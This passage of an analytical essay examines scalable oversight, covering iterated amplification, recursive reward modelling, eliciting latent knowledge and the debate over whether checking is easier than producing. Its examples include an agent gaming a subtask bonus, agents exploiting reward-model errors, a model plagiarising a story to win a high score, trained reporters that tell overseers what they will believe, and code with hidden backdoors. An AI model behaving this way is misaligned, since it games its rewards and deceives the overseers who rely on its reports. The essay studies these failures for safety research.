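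The comparison with organisations is also weaker than it looks. A good engineering firm employs specialists with years of training, whereas copies of X differ only in the questions they receive. The firm also finds out when its bridges crack, but for tasks beyond human scale nobody notices the failures in time. Still, the assumption is modest and isn't stated in terms of checking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same idea. It proposes "amplified oversight", which systematically reduces any question that is too hard to supervise to questions that people can supervise. In that paper, it is still a hypothesis that people can supervise the reduced questions.

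### Language models trained on combined answers

The closest recent test of the method is by Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. They start with a model that can solve simple problems. They split harder problems into simple ones, combine the model's answers by a fixed rule, and train the model on the results. The model then labels still harder problems, and so on for several rounds. For comparison, they train a model on its own direct answers to the harder problems.

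In one experiment, language models from the Qwen family answered questions that take two to four steps, such as when the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died. The model first answered who issued it (King George III) and then when he died (1820). Training on answers built from these steps improved models of all three sizes tested, while training on direct answers did little. The multi-step answers helped even though many were wrong, with only 45% correct for the smallest model and 65% for the largest in the first round. Accuracy on four-step questions also rose during the first two rounds, when the model had trained only on two- and three-step questions.

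Shin and colleagues also give a condition under which the team beats the single copy. Let ε be the chance that at least one subanswer is wrong, and ξ the chance that the rule gives a wrong result even from correct subanswers. The combined answer is then wrong with a probability of at most ε + ξ, so it is more reliable than the model's direct answer whenever

ε + ξ < the model's error rate on the whole question.

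For example, if a question has four parts and the model gets each wrong 5% of the time, ε is at most 20%. With a perfect rule, splitting helps if the model gets the whole question wrong more than 20% of the time. This lets researchers measure Christiano's assumption, but only for tasks with known answers. For transit design, nobody can measure any of the three quantities.

Their smaller experiments show each part of the condition failing. In one, models find routes through a chain of rooms. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with 80.9% on chains of two to thirteen rooms, while one that began with 79.9% ended with 19.4%. In another, models add long numbers in blocks. To add 1160 and 2245, the rule adds 11 to 22 and 60 to 45, then writes the results side by side as 33105. The right answer is 3405, because the second sum carries into the first. Training on such answers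 improved the model at first, then made it worse. Leaving out the sums that carry between blocks fixed the problem, but the researchers could do this only because they knew where their rule went wrong, which someone who splits a question about economic policy usually won't know.

Even correct answers can leave gaps in what a model learns from them. In a third task, the model finds the longest run of one repeated symbol in a string, and the rule takes the longer of the runs found in the string's two halves, so a combined answer can never be longer than the longest run in either half. The model did well overall but failed almost completely on runs that crossed the join and were at least three symbols longer than any run within either half. A similar gap appeared when models wrote chains of computer commands. They got 88% right when all the commands had appeared in training chains, but 46% when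 none had, even though they had learned every command separately.

These results are good evidence that a language model can learn from its own combined answers. They don't test Christiano's assumption about people, because Shin and colleagues supplied every split and every rule for combining answers.

Other work repeats the loop without splitting up the task. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), several copies of a model debate a question, a majority vote settles the answer, and the copies train on the results before debating again. The company Deep Cogito says on the page for *Cogito v1 preview* that it trained its models by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". VentureBeat, in *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, describes this as using more computation to get better answers and then training the model to reproduce the improved reasoning. That process is much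 closer to AlphaGo Zero's training than to a person coordinating a team.

### Models that learn to delegate

If a model could play the role of H, people wouldn't have to split up the tasks. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty et al., 2026) trained a language model to hand parts of a task to fresh copies of itself, which can delegate further. In a game about crafting items from other items, this team of copies and a model working alone both trained on medium-difficulty tasks. The team then solved 88% of the hard tasks and the single model solved 20%, although the single model had enough memory for all of them. On a set of 50 difficult research questions, the team solved 40% and the single model 24%, but the team took 18 times as long on the questions that both could answer.

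This supports the claim that coordinated copies of a model can do better than one, even when the model does the coordinating. But the team also received scores for its subtasks during training, so delegation may not explain the whole difference. The method differs from amplification in that the model still delegates when people use it, instead of being distilled to give a single fast answer, and in that its training depends on outside scores. For example, a program checks the results in the crafting game, and another language model judges the subtasks in the research questions.

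Gandhi and colleagues tried giving the model a bonus for each subtask that its copies completed. The model learned to launch many easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate on the real tasks collapsed. They avoided this by basing the bonus on the share of subtasks completed.

In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a small model learned to delegate from examples that a much larger model had produced, so its training didn't depend on its own amplified answers. When a model invents a subtask, the subtask comes with no correct answer to check against. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) therefore has the model write success criteria before a copy begins the work. If the reward for the whole task also trained those criteria, the model could learn to write lenient ones and meet them without getting any better, so the researchers train the criteria against an external verifier or judge.

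## What it means to say that checking is easier than producing

H could check a link with certainty in the shortest-path task but had no way to check a subanswer in permutation powering. People who want to supervise AI systems often rely on the general claim that "verification is easier than generation". In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei makes the more cautious claim that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. His examples include sudoku and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works.

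Few people would deny that checking is easier than producing for some tasks. As a general claim, though, it can mean several things, and not all of them are true. It matters whether checking is easy or only easier than producing, whether the checker must handle every possible submission, whether he gets an explanation, whether the producer is trying to fool him, and whether he has to find a flaw or rule out all flaws.

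### The argument from the halting problem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, attacked the unrestricted claim in four steps:

1. People who believe that verification is easier than generation often got the idea from NP problems, such as solving equations. For those problems the idea amounts to P ≠ NP.
2. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify.
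3. P ≠ NP therefore supports only a narrower claim: among problems for which verification is easy, it is easier than generation.
4. Outside NP the order can reverse. Anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, but no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

The impossibility in the last step is an old result about the halting problem. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge explains it in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, along with an extension that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Rice showed that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether its behaviour has some particular property. Some programs halt only if a mathematical conjecture is false, so a procedure that could tell whether any program halts would also settle those conjectures.

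The first three steps seem right, and the third could even be a little stronger. NP includes all of P, so P ≠ NP implies only that *some* problems in NP are harder to solve than to check. Aaronson points out in *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?* that even if P ≠ NP, the hardest problems in NP could still be easy to solve on average. Commenters on Wentworth's post argued mostly about the fourth step.

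### Who chooses the example

Someone writing a halting program can choose any program that halts, while the checker has to judge whatever program they are given. Several commenters thought this made the comparison unfair. One observed that if the task were to list *every* object with some property, producing the list could not be easier than checking it, because the checker could make their own list and compare the two.

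Another commenter suggested a better example, semiprimes, which are numbers made by multiplying two primes. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 takes a minute, but someone given only 8,051 has to search for its factors to tell whether it is a semiprime. With large enough primes, this search becomes infeasible.

Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses the same arithmetic to illustrate the opposite. Suppose Cook multiplies two 1000-digit primes and asks you for the factors. You have practically no chance of finding them, but if you did, he could check them in a split second. The producer here has to work on a number that somebody else chose, whereas in the semiprime example the producer chooses the number and so already has the factors.

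Another weakness of the halting example is that the programs easiest to write are also easy to check. A checker can quickly see that a program with no loops or recursion will always halt. A commenter extended the point to any simple recipe for producing things, because the checker can run the recipe and see whether it produces the object he was given. This fails if the recipe uses secret random choices. A producer who starts from 256 random bits could have made any of 2²⁵⁶ objects, far too many for the checker to try.

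Hashes show how a secret can make checking harder than producing. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string, and nobody knows how to recover the input from that string. Anyone can pick a large prime and compute its hash, but a person who sees only the string has no practical way to tell whether it came from a prime. The same strings are therefore easy to produce and hard to check, which the halting example doesn't show.

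In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike defends the slogan but accepts exceptions from cryptography. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and writing your signature is easier than judging whether a scribble is yours. He cares about whether the slogan fails for the tasks people are interested in. An audience member replied that checking is the easy part with digital signatures, since everyone can verify one but nobody can forge one without the secret key. Cryptographers designed digital signatures that way, whereas nobody has designed transit plans so that the public can check them.

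### Sand piles, and sending work back

Christiano answered Wentworth with a more mundane example. Suppose you want a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a 12-inch pile, but you would need very precise instruments and some philosophical clarification of "tall" to judge a pile of 6.0000001 inches. Making a tall pile is therefore easier than judging every possible pile. It is still easy to see that somebody else has made a tall pile, and if theirs is borderline, you can ask for a taller one.

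Christiano would treat programs the same way. If he asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, he can reject it without working out whether the search will ever end. A checker may reject good work that he can't judge, as long as he doesn't accept bad work.

Websites already do this, according to a commenter. Most of them don't let users enter raw HTML, the code for web pages, because it is hard to verify that it is harmless. They accept simpler formats that are much easier to make safe. Programmers also avoid the general problem, as *Design implement and verify* explains. They develop a program together with their understanding of why it works, rather than starting with an arbitrary program and then trying to prove that it works.

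Rejecting any work the checker can't judge answers the halting example, provided that the producer can find good work in a form the checker can judge. This loses nothing in the sand example, but a city that rejects every transit plan its officials can't follow may lose the best ones. A cautious human limits HCH's variants in the same way.

### Checking with a proof

A checker can do far more if the producer has to supply evidence. A commenter pointed out that "verification" might mean checking a program itself or checking a proof about it. No general procedure can decide whether a program computes a given function, but a checker can easily decide whether a text is a valid proof that it does, by going through the proof line by line.

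The same is true of the earlier examples. Once the producer hands over the two factors of a semiprime, the checker multiplies them and tests that each is prime, which a computer can do quickly. With the halting problem, the producer can say how many steps the program takes, and the checker runs it for that many steps and sees whether it has stopped. If somebody else chose the program, checking is then easier than producing, because no general method will find that number or report that there isn't one.

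Another commenter argued that anyone who knows that their program halts must have a reason for thinking so, either a proof or a process they trust. If they share that reason, checking it only repeats part of the work they have already done. Checking looks harder than producing when they withhold the reason, because the checker then has to reconstruct it.

### Decision problems and proof systems

One commenter restated this in terms of complexity theory. P and NP are classes of decision problems (yes-or-no questions), not of proof systems. A proof system defines what counts as evidence for a "yes" and how to check it. In the school's exam problem, the evidence is the finished timetable that the clerk checks.

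The commenter granted Wentworth that in one fixed proof system, producing proofs can be easier than checking them. But a checker who may choose the proof system can always avoid this:

1. Take a decision problem and any valid proof system for it, S₁.
2. Let A be an algorithm that finds an S₁-proof if there is one, and otherwise reports that there is none.
3. Define a new system, S₂, in which every "proof" is a blank page. The checker ignores the page, runs A on the question, and answers "yes" if A finds an S₁-proof.
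4. Checking in S₂ is then no harder than producing proofs in S₁.

In the school example, the clerk accepts an empty envelope and works out a timetable himself. As the commenter said, this is just the trivial fact that every problem in P is also in NP. P ≠ NP adds that for some problems, at least one proof system makes checking manageable, but no proof system makes producing manageable.

The argument shows that checking is never harder than producing if both parties face the same question and the checker can run the producer's algorithm, A, and knows that A is correct. But a checker who runs A himself saves no work. Someone supervising a more capable AI system can't reproduce its reasoning, and if A is the AI system, its correctness is what the supervisor wanted to check. The argument also doesn't apply when the producer picks the question, as with semiprimes and hashes, because the producer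 never had to run A.

### Easier and easy

Checking an answer is easier than producing it if checking takes less work, and easy if the checker can readily do it. If a plan would take a thousand years of expert work to produce and a hundred to check, checking is ten times easier, but an official with only a month to spare still could not do it. The total of a short column of figures, by contrast, is easy to check but no easier to check than to produce.

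*A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions*, by the blogger masinister, proves a result in which checking is easier than producing but still hard. A reduction is a program that turns every question of one kind into a question of another kind with the same answer. To check a proposed reduction, you have to show that it preserves the answer for *every* input of a given length. Even for questions that a computer can answer quickly, this is as hard as any problem in co-NP. Deciding whether a correct reduction of limited size exists is one level harder, in a hierarchy of problems that extends upwards from NP and co-NP. Computer scientists generally believe that these levels differ. If so, checking a reduction is easier than finding out whether one exists, but nobody has a fast general method for either.

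Supervision depends on checking being easy, not just easier than producing, because the checker has to be able to do it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guesses that Christiano really believes this stronger claim.

### Producers who try to fool the checker

Wentworth didn't accept the sand pile as a summary of his argument. He thought checking becomes hard when an adversary wants bad work to pass. The checker then has to be right about every possible submission, because the adversary will look for one he gets wrong. Sending back whatever is unclear doesn't help, since the adversary is looking for bad work that seems clear, such as a pile that measures 12 inches but is only a thin layer of sand over a box.

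Christiano based the claim on everyday experience rather than on NP. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, that people often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and that he can tell software is useful to him more easily than he can write it. Wentworth replied that reviewing only seems easy because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review papers. Christiano answered that if including an error meant a death sentence, nobody would feel competent to write papers either. He also thought that delegating work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud.

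Whether an unreliable check is good enough depends on how much damage one failure could do. Suppose a check has an independent 10% chance of catching each fraud. Over 20 frauds, the chance of catching at least one is about 88%, so a system that cheats repeatedly during training will probably get caught, and its designers can respond. But the same check misses any given fraud nine times out of ten, which is too often if a single fraud could do irreparable damage.

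Wentworth also questioned the everyday examples. People tend to outsource work whose quality they can see, so most of their experience of delegation is with easily checked tasks. This seems right, and it makes their successes little evidence about tasks that nobody has been willing to delegate. Ordinary delegation also relies on more than checking. A commenter observed that companies let some employees write HTML that they wouldn't accept from strangers. Reviewers look at the code, but they assume good intent, and the company can fire or sue anyone who abuses its trust.

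### Showing a flaw and showing that there is none

Wentworth gave secure software as an example of something easier to write than to verify. Christiano agreed about *arbitrary* software, and attributed the difficulty almost entirely to what he called the "position of the interior". An attacker can hide a weakness in one place, while the defender has to look everywhere. But he thought the slogan also applied to finding flaws. It is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but in practice it is quite easy to confirm a *correct* claim that it has one. AI systems could search for problems, and people would only need to confirm what the systems found. Debate, which a later section covers, builds on this idea.

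You can show that a program has a flaw with one input that makes it misbehave, but to show that it has none, you have to account for every input. This is the difference between NP and co-NP. In *Testing v. informal reasoning*, Luu quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, though Luu objects to people who use it to rank informal reasoning above testing. The halting problem is lopsided in the same way, because you can confirm that a program stops by watching it stop, but however long you watch it run, it might still stop later.

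P ≠ NP means that no fast algorithm exists for any of the hardest NP problems. Finding one would disprove it, but *Respect the P v NP Problem* explains that proving it requires ruling out every possible algorithm, including strange ones that don't search for a solution at all.

A commenter under Wentworth's post applied the distinction to AI-written plans. He thought the question of whether a plan is free of hidden messages was "more co-NPish than NP-ish", because even someone who sees the whole plan can't easily confirm that it contains none. The question of whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world may be closer to PSPACE, because the answer depends on every reply that others might make, as in the game five-in-a-row.

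Another commenter asked how confirming flaws could be enough. If an AI system reports a problem, people can fix it and ask again, but eventually they want the system to report that nothing is wrong *and* to have reason to believe it. Repairs can also conflict. For example, a medical test can easily avoid false alarms by labelling everyone healthy, or avoid missed cases by labelling everyone ill, but avoiding both is much harder. The objection is a good one, because a report of "no flaws found" is useful only if the system would probably have found a flaw and would have reported it. People can't infer either from how easily they can confirm the flaws it does report.

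### Would anyone notice a counterexample?

Christiano challenged Wentworth to produce software with a vulnerability that is very hard to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth replied that he would not expect to notice such cases even if they were common. He argued that if someone did present one, it would be hard to verify that it was real, so the lack of known examples is very weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately confusing C programs.

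Christiano had already looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking code that does something malicious. He reported that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He also thought researchers could look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, or flaws that only an expert can confirm, instead of looking only for flaws that are impossible to confirm. Disputed claims about software can also be settled eventually. If Alice claims to have found a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by attacking the system.

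Christiano's argument is the stronger one for software. If flaws that are hard to confirm were common, some of them should have turned up as successful attacks whose explanations experts couldn't follow. But this argument depends on being able to run the attack, so Wentworth's reply still applies where that is impossible, as with a forecast of a city's population in 2060. Contest entries also show only what human authors can hide, and Christiano himself said that the relevant question is what a slightly superhuman AI could find.

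Wentworth's other evidence was that juries are notoriously unreliable. He inferred that there must be cases where one lawyer points out a real problem in the other's argument and an ordinary person can't verify it. He thought it a large jump to assume that cleverer people don't face similar cases. A commenter noted that juries might be unreliable for other reasons, since the court may explain the criteria badly or the jurors may ignore them. Jury errors would support Wentworth only if jurors sincerely tried to apply the criteria and failed, and if their verdicts were unreliable given the arguments the lawyers actually made, not just given the facts. Without evidence that separates these causes, the unreliability of juries is weak evidence for his claim. Christiano left the discussion without replying on this point.

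### Four cases

The slogan comes out differently depending on what the producer has to produce:

| | Factors of a given number | Bridge design | Source code that may hide a backdoor | Philosophical argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is checking easier than producing? | Yes, enormously | Usually | For usefulness, yes; for security, often not | Unclear |
| Is checking easy? | Yes | Only for specialists | No | No |
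| Can the checker reject whatever is unclear? | No need | Yes, at some cost in originality | Yes, by insisting on simple code | Yes, but he may lose the best arguments |
| Does an explanation help? | No need | Yes, a great deal | Yes, if it is a formal proof | Only partly |
| Does a dishonest producer make checking harder? | No | Yes | Yes, very much | Yes |
| Can a critic demonstrate a flaw? | Yes | Often | Yes, by running the attack | Sometimes |
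| Can anyone show that there is no flaw? | Yes | Only for the dangers considered | Only relative to a specification | No agreed method |

Checking a factorisation is easier than producing one on every reading of the claim, because the only requirements are that the factors are prime and that their product is the given number. A dishonest producer can't hide an error, and the checker doesn't need to know how the producer found the factors. These features make factorisation a poor guide to the other three cases.

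A bridge design comes with calculations that other engineers can repeat, so checking it usually takes less work than designing it. But they can only check for dangers they know about. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, because the wind made its deck twist in a way its designers had not allowed for. They were honest, and competent by the standards of the time. A dishonest designer could deliberately choose a weakness that the usual calculations leave out.

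A backdoor is a hidden way into a program that its author can use later. Ordinary use won't reveal it, so a visitor who finds that a website works hasn't checked whether it is secure. Tests aren't enough to establish security either. Aniva, Sun and colleagues argue in *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* that a finite set of tests can't separate correct code from code that is merely plausible. They want each claim of correctness to come with a proof that a machine can check against an explicit specification, which is an exact statement of what the program should do. *How to solve secure program synthesis* describes a setup where a powerful AI system writes both the code and the proof, and a conventional theorem prover, with no AI in it, checks the proof. The claim that the code has no flaw then comes with evidence that is easy to check, even if the system that produced it is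 dishonest.

The difficulty then moves to the specification. A program can satisfy its specification perfectly and still do harm that the specification doesn't mention. *When is a Verified Program Secure?* (2026), from UW PLSE, a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, gives an example that comes from the hardware rather than the code. Modern processors save time by carrying out instructions before they know whether the program will need them, which can make a program insecure. A proof about the program alone doesn't cover this behavior.

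A philosophical argument, such as one about how much people owe to future generations, has no specification. A reader can show that a step doesn't follow or that the conclusion contradicts something the author accepts. But philosophers often disagree about whether an objection succeeds, so even a correct objection may be hard to confirm. Writing out the argument in more detail helps readers check the logic but not the choice of premises. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), is most optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, but these are of little use for evaluating arguments like this one.

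For some tasks, it may be unclear whether there is a right answer to check for. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, calls a task "fully verifiable" if the input determines the correct output, and "unverifiable" if correctness depends partly on subjective matters that no extra information could settle. His examples of unverifiable tasks include creative writing and open-ended advice. Some philosophical questions may also belong in this category, though philosophers disagree about that. A task can be fully verifiable in Majumdar's sense and still not be checkable. For example, whether a given program halts depends only on the program and its input, but no general procedure can answer the question.

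## Which versions of amplification need answers to be easy to check

X can learn from the combined system Amplify^H(X) in two ways. In imitative amplification, X learns to predict the system's answers. In reward-based amplification, X proposes answers, the system scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores are useful only if H, with help, can tell good answers from bad ones, so reward-based amplification depends on answers being easy to check. Imitative amplification depends on H being able to produce the answers with help.

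Which demand is harder to meet depends on the task. Checking is trivial when the task is to factor a large number, and very hard when it is to certify that a design has no hidden flaw.

### Factoring a 1024-bit number

Suppose somebody multiplies two 512-bit primes and asks H to find them from the product, N, which is about 308 digits long. With trial division, H divides N by 2, 3, 4 and so on until a number divides it exactly. The smaller prime can be almost as large as the square root of N, so there are up to 2⁵¹² candidates, or about 10¹⁵⁴, which is far too many to try. Much faster methods exist, but even these take an enormous computing effort on a number this size, so assume that H knows only trial division. If someone proposes two factors, H can check them with one multiplication.

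Ideal HCH can factor N. Hugh asks one copy to search the lower half of the candidates and another to search the upper half. Each copy halves its range again, and after 512 halvings every range contains a single candidate, so no Hugh has to do more than one long division. The tree contains about 2⁵¹³ Hughs. Those at the bottom check every candidate, and each Hugh higher up can repeat the check before passing a factor on, so false reports are caught early. But if a copy overlooks the real factor, the Hugh at the top learns only that somebody made a mistake.

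Imitative amplification would have trouble building up to the same search by doubling. X would first learn whether one given candidate divides N, then whether either of two does, then any of four, much as it learned successively higher powers of σ in the permutation task. To answer for a whole range at once without searching it, X needs a shortcut. It found one for permutations of up to 64 items, but nobody knows one for factoring that is fast enough. X also has very little to learn from, because almost no range contains a factor. An X that always answers "no" predicts the team's answers almost perfectly, and the team that consults this X will answer "no" about the full range too.

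Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that imitation leads to HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. No team that could exist would find the factors, so X has no correct answer to copy. The designers could choose the primes themselves and show X the answers, but they would have no such answers to show it for tasks beyond human scale.

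In reward-based amplification, X proposes two factors and H multiplies them. H gives a score of 1 if the product is N and neither factor is 1, and 0 otherwise, without needing to know how X found the factors. Easy checking is necessary here but not sufficient, because X also has to succeed occasionally. If it guesses at random, it will get 0 every time and learn nothing. It might succeed if it began with small numbers such as 8,051 and learned a method that carries over to larger ones. If X does find a method that H could never have worked out, the scores will reinforce it, whereas imitation would train X to give the team's wrong answer.

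### Certifying that a design has no hidden flaw

Now suppose H has to decide whether the program that controls a city's tram signals is safe. The program reads 300 sensors, each either on or off, and sets the signals. It has a flaw if some combination of readings makes it send two trams onto the same stretch of track. If someone names such a combination, H can check it by running the program on it. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and unless someone finds a proof that covers them all, H has no quick way to confirm that none is dangerous.

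Ideal HCH can give each combination to a different Hugh, which works if Hugh can recognise dangerous signals. A real team tries a few thousand combinations, finds nothing, and answers that the program is safe. X then learns to give the same answer without any better grounds for it.

Training X with rewards makes the problem worse than training it by imitation. H can only score the claim "this program is safe" by looking for flaws, and if H finds none, the claim gets a high score even if it is false. If X also writes the program, reinforcement learning tries a huge number of programs and reinforces any that pass, including those whose flaws H misses. An imitator would make roughly the same mistakes as H's team, which H may have some experience of catching.

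So rewards work better than imitation for factoring but worse here. Imitation doesn't give a reliable answer to either question, but unlike rewards, it doesn't train X to get past H's checks.

### When X imitates a search

The distinction between imitation and rewards becomes less sharp if H searches for answers. A researcher posting as William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, compared one training step of each kind. Let *a* be a possible answer to a question, and s(*a*) the score that Amplify^H(X) gives when someone asks it how good *a* is. His imitative step works like this:

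1. Take X's current answer.
2. Draw other possible answers at random, score each one, and keep the answer with the highest score.
3. Train X to give that answer.

In the reward-based step, X draws an answer *a* from its own range of likely answers, and the training program adjusts X in the direction

s(*a*) × ∇ log p(*a*)

where p(*a*) is the probability that X gives *a*, and ∇ log p(*a*) is the change to X that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. A high score therefore moves X a long way towards giving *a* again, and a score near zero hardly moves it. William_S claimed that with perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both steps lead X to the answer with the highest score.

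Commenters Wei Dai and Rohin Shah objected that the imitative step didn't sound like imitation. Shah described a simpler version, in which the designers ask Amplify^H(X) many questions and train X on its answers. Christiano and colleagues had done this in their 2018 experiments. William_S replied that H may use any method to reach an answer, including searching all possible answers for the one with the highest score, in which case X would be imitating a search.

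Christiano gave Wei Dai a recipe for this. To solve a problem, H asks X to solve it twice and generates a third candidate at random. H then evaluates the three and returns the best. If X imitates the result and the process repeats, H's answer is a single random candidate after the first round, the best of three after the second, and the best of 2ⁿ − 1 after *n* rounds. Imitation can copy reinforcement learning this way with roughly the same amount of computation, but Christiano warned that it then has the same dangers. He wanted to split the problem in a different way that would avoid them.

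Both sides seem right. Imitation doesn't require H to search for answers, but it allows it, and an H who relies on searching needs to recognise good answers just as much as an H who scores them.

### Recursive reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that, for many tasks people care about, evaluating the outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They also assume that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. In their method, an AI agent trains to get high scores from a "reward model" fitted to the user's judgments.

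For outcomes that the user can't evaluate alone, Leike and colleagues repeat the process. The user first trains an agent A₁ without help. A₁ then helps the user evaluate a more capable agent, A₂, which helps evaluate A₃, and so on. In one of their examples, an agent writes a fantasy novel. The user doesn't want to read the whole book for every score, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, although few could write a good novel.

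The method is a kind of iterated amplification in which the user only has to divide up the evaluation of the novel. This looks easier than dividing up the writing, as H has to do in imitative amplification. But the division has to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the plot comes from another book, nothing stops the agent from copying one. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation and another could point out what that division leaves out.

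They also name an exception to their assumption. Judging the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as finding it, but they expect checking to become easier again if the user also asks for an explanation. For example, suppose the question is whether N has a factor between 2 and 2⁵⁰⁰. The user can't easily check a bare "no". If the agent also supplies N's two prime factors, the user can confirm the answer by multiplying them, testing that they are prime and seeing that both are larger than 2⁵⁰⁰. The tram program has no explanation this short unless someone can prove that it is safe.

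Leike and colleagues compare each further level of assistance to a more complicated formula in logic. Finding factors has the form ∃x φ(x), meaning "there is an x that passes the test φ". Designing a safe tram program has the form

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

or "there is a program x such that, for every combination of readings y, the signals are safe". A₂ proposes a program, A₁ looks for readings that break it, and the user only has to judge one program on one set of readings. But the formula covers every y, while the training covers only those that A₁ thinks to try. If A₁ misses a dangerous combination, A₂ gets a high score for an unsafe program.

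Because of this comparison, they also cite the belief that P ≠ NP to support their assumption. This is weak evidence because, as Wentworth pointed out, P ≠ NP only concerns problems whose answers are easy to check.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the main danger is that an agent will learn to exploit errors in the reward model. In an Atari experiment that they reproduce, researchers trained a reward model, froze it, and trained a new agent to get high scores from it. The agent's scores from the reward model rose while its actual game scores fell sharply. Continued feedback during training lets the user correct such errors, and they cite several experiments in which agents learned well from a reward model. But in Atari games, researchers can use the game score to see when something has gone wrong, and tasks beyond human scale have no such check.

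### Why Christiano expected to need rewards

In a comment under William_S's post, Christiano said that reinforcement learning was the distillation method he usually had in mind. One reason was competition with other developers, who will train AI systems to search for whatever works. He thought that trying many actions and choosing the highest-scoring one was a good enough method that a competitive system had to be able to use it. Safe systems that perform much worse may not get used. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he pointed out that if delegating to AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people may have no good way to opt out.

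Rewards also let X use answers that H could not have derived, provided that H can recognise them as good. Hubinger warns that rewards may produce ideas that are convincing but not good. The designers will notice a bad idea if it fails as soon as someone tries it, but they will overestimate how well rewards work if the failure takes years to appear.

Another reason comes from Arbital's *Against mimicry*, where Christiano argues that most realistic systems can't copy human performance exactly in any rich domain, because people and machines are good at different things. In his example, a robot learns to stack blocks from a person. If the robot can't reproduce what the person usually does, it may copy something the person does only occasionally, such as a failed attempt, because that is easier. A robot scored on its stacking would instead stack as well as it can in its own way. In amplification,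 the problem gets worse as training proceeds, because Amplify^H(X) eventually becomes too sophisticated for X to copy exactly.

In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that seeking approval suits weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the user, while imitation suits systems powerful enough to copy people successfully. Practical systems will probably be very strong in some respects and weaker than people in others, so he looked for a way to combine the two methods.

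Wei Dai was not persuaded, because if H would give some wrong answer a high score, a long enough training run will find that answer and train X to give it. An H who searches can decide how many candidates to try and avoid kinds that might mislead, whereas a training program searches blindly. Christiano replied that H's weaknesses need fixing anyway, because H searches too. He also suggested penalising X for moving too far from an imitation of the team. William_S agreed that the problem affects both methods. He hoped that H's team could put more effort into judging each new answer as the number of answers grows, or could reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one, but he said that both ideas still had to be worked out.

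Wei Dai has the stronger argument on one point. An H who compares a hundred candidates gives a misleading answer a hundred chances to be accepted, and a training run may give it many millions. But if H can find what H needs among only a hundred candidates, imitation may be enough, and the case for using rewards depends on tasks that need far more candidates.

### Knowing what X knows about its own answer

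In 2016, Christiano gave the name "informed oversight" to a problem that any scoring system has to solve. To judge an answer, the overseer has to know whatever X knows about it. In one of his examples, X is supposed to write an original story but plagiarizes one from an obscure magazine. Copying is easy for X, but H would have to search through everything ever published to detect it. H gives the story a high score, so X learns to copy. Even if H were a much better critic than X, it might not know that the story was copied. Christiano later clarified that the overseer needs to know the facts that X knows but doesn't need to understand everything about how X works.

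Amplification is meant to supply these facts by having copies of X help H judge. If X can tell that the story comes from a magazine, so can its copies, and H can ask them where it comes from. For the tram program, H might ask which sensor readings are most likely to cause trouble. William_S describes how X could learn to help. When H has to judge an action in a video game, X answers the question "What is the most useful information to provide about the consequences of this action?" and gets a score for how useful the information is.

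This works only if the copies tell H what they know. H also scored their earlier answers, and if H couldn't check whether a story was original, "yes, it's original" may have scored just as high when it was false as when it was true. The copies may therefore have learned to say what H finds plausible.

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, analysed this difficulty in a 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge", meaning getting a model to reveal information it has but doesn't report. The report imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system includes a predictor, which works out what the cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the footage looks normal, although the predictor may have represented the theft in order to predict that footage. The designers train another part of the system, the reporter,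 to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can only train it on cases where people know the answer, and two kinds of reporter do equally well on those:

- A direct translator reports what the predictor has worked out about the diamond.
- A human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage would believe, and says that.

They give different answers when the thief fools people, but the training data can't correct the human simulator in those cases because people label them wrongly.

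The report considers using AI assistants, as amplification does, to help people understand the vault better. People could then label harder cases correctly, and a human simulator would have to simulate these better-informed people. But training may find ways of predicting the world that people and their assistants would not discover by doing science with the resources they have. The assisted people would then still miss some thefts, and a reporter that simulates them would miss the same ones. The researchers were looking for the worst case, so their counterexample doesn't show how often such help would fail in practice. It does show that H may be unable to learn what a single copy of X knows, even with a team that contains many copies.

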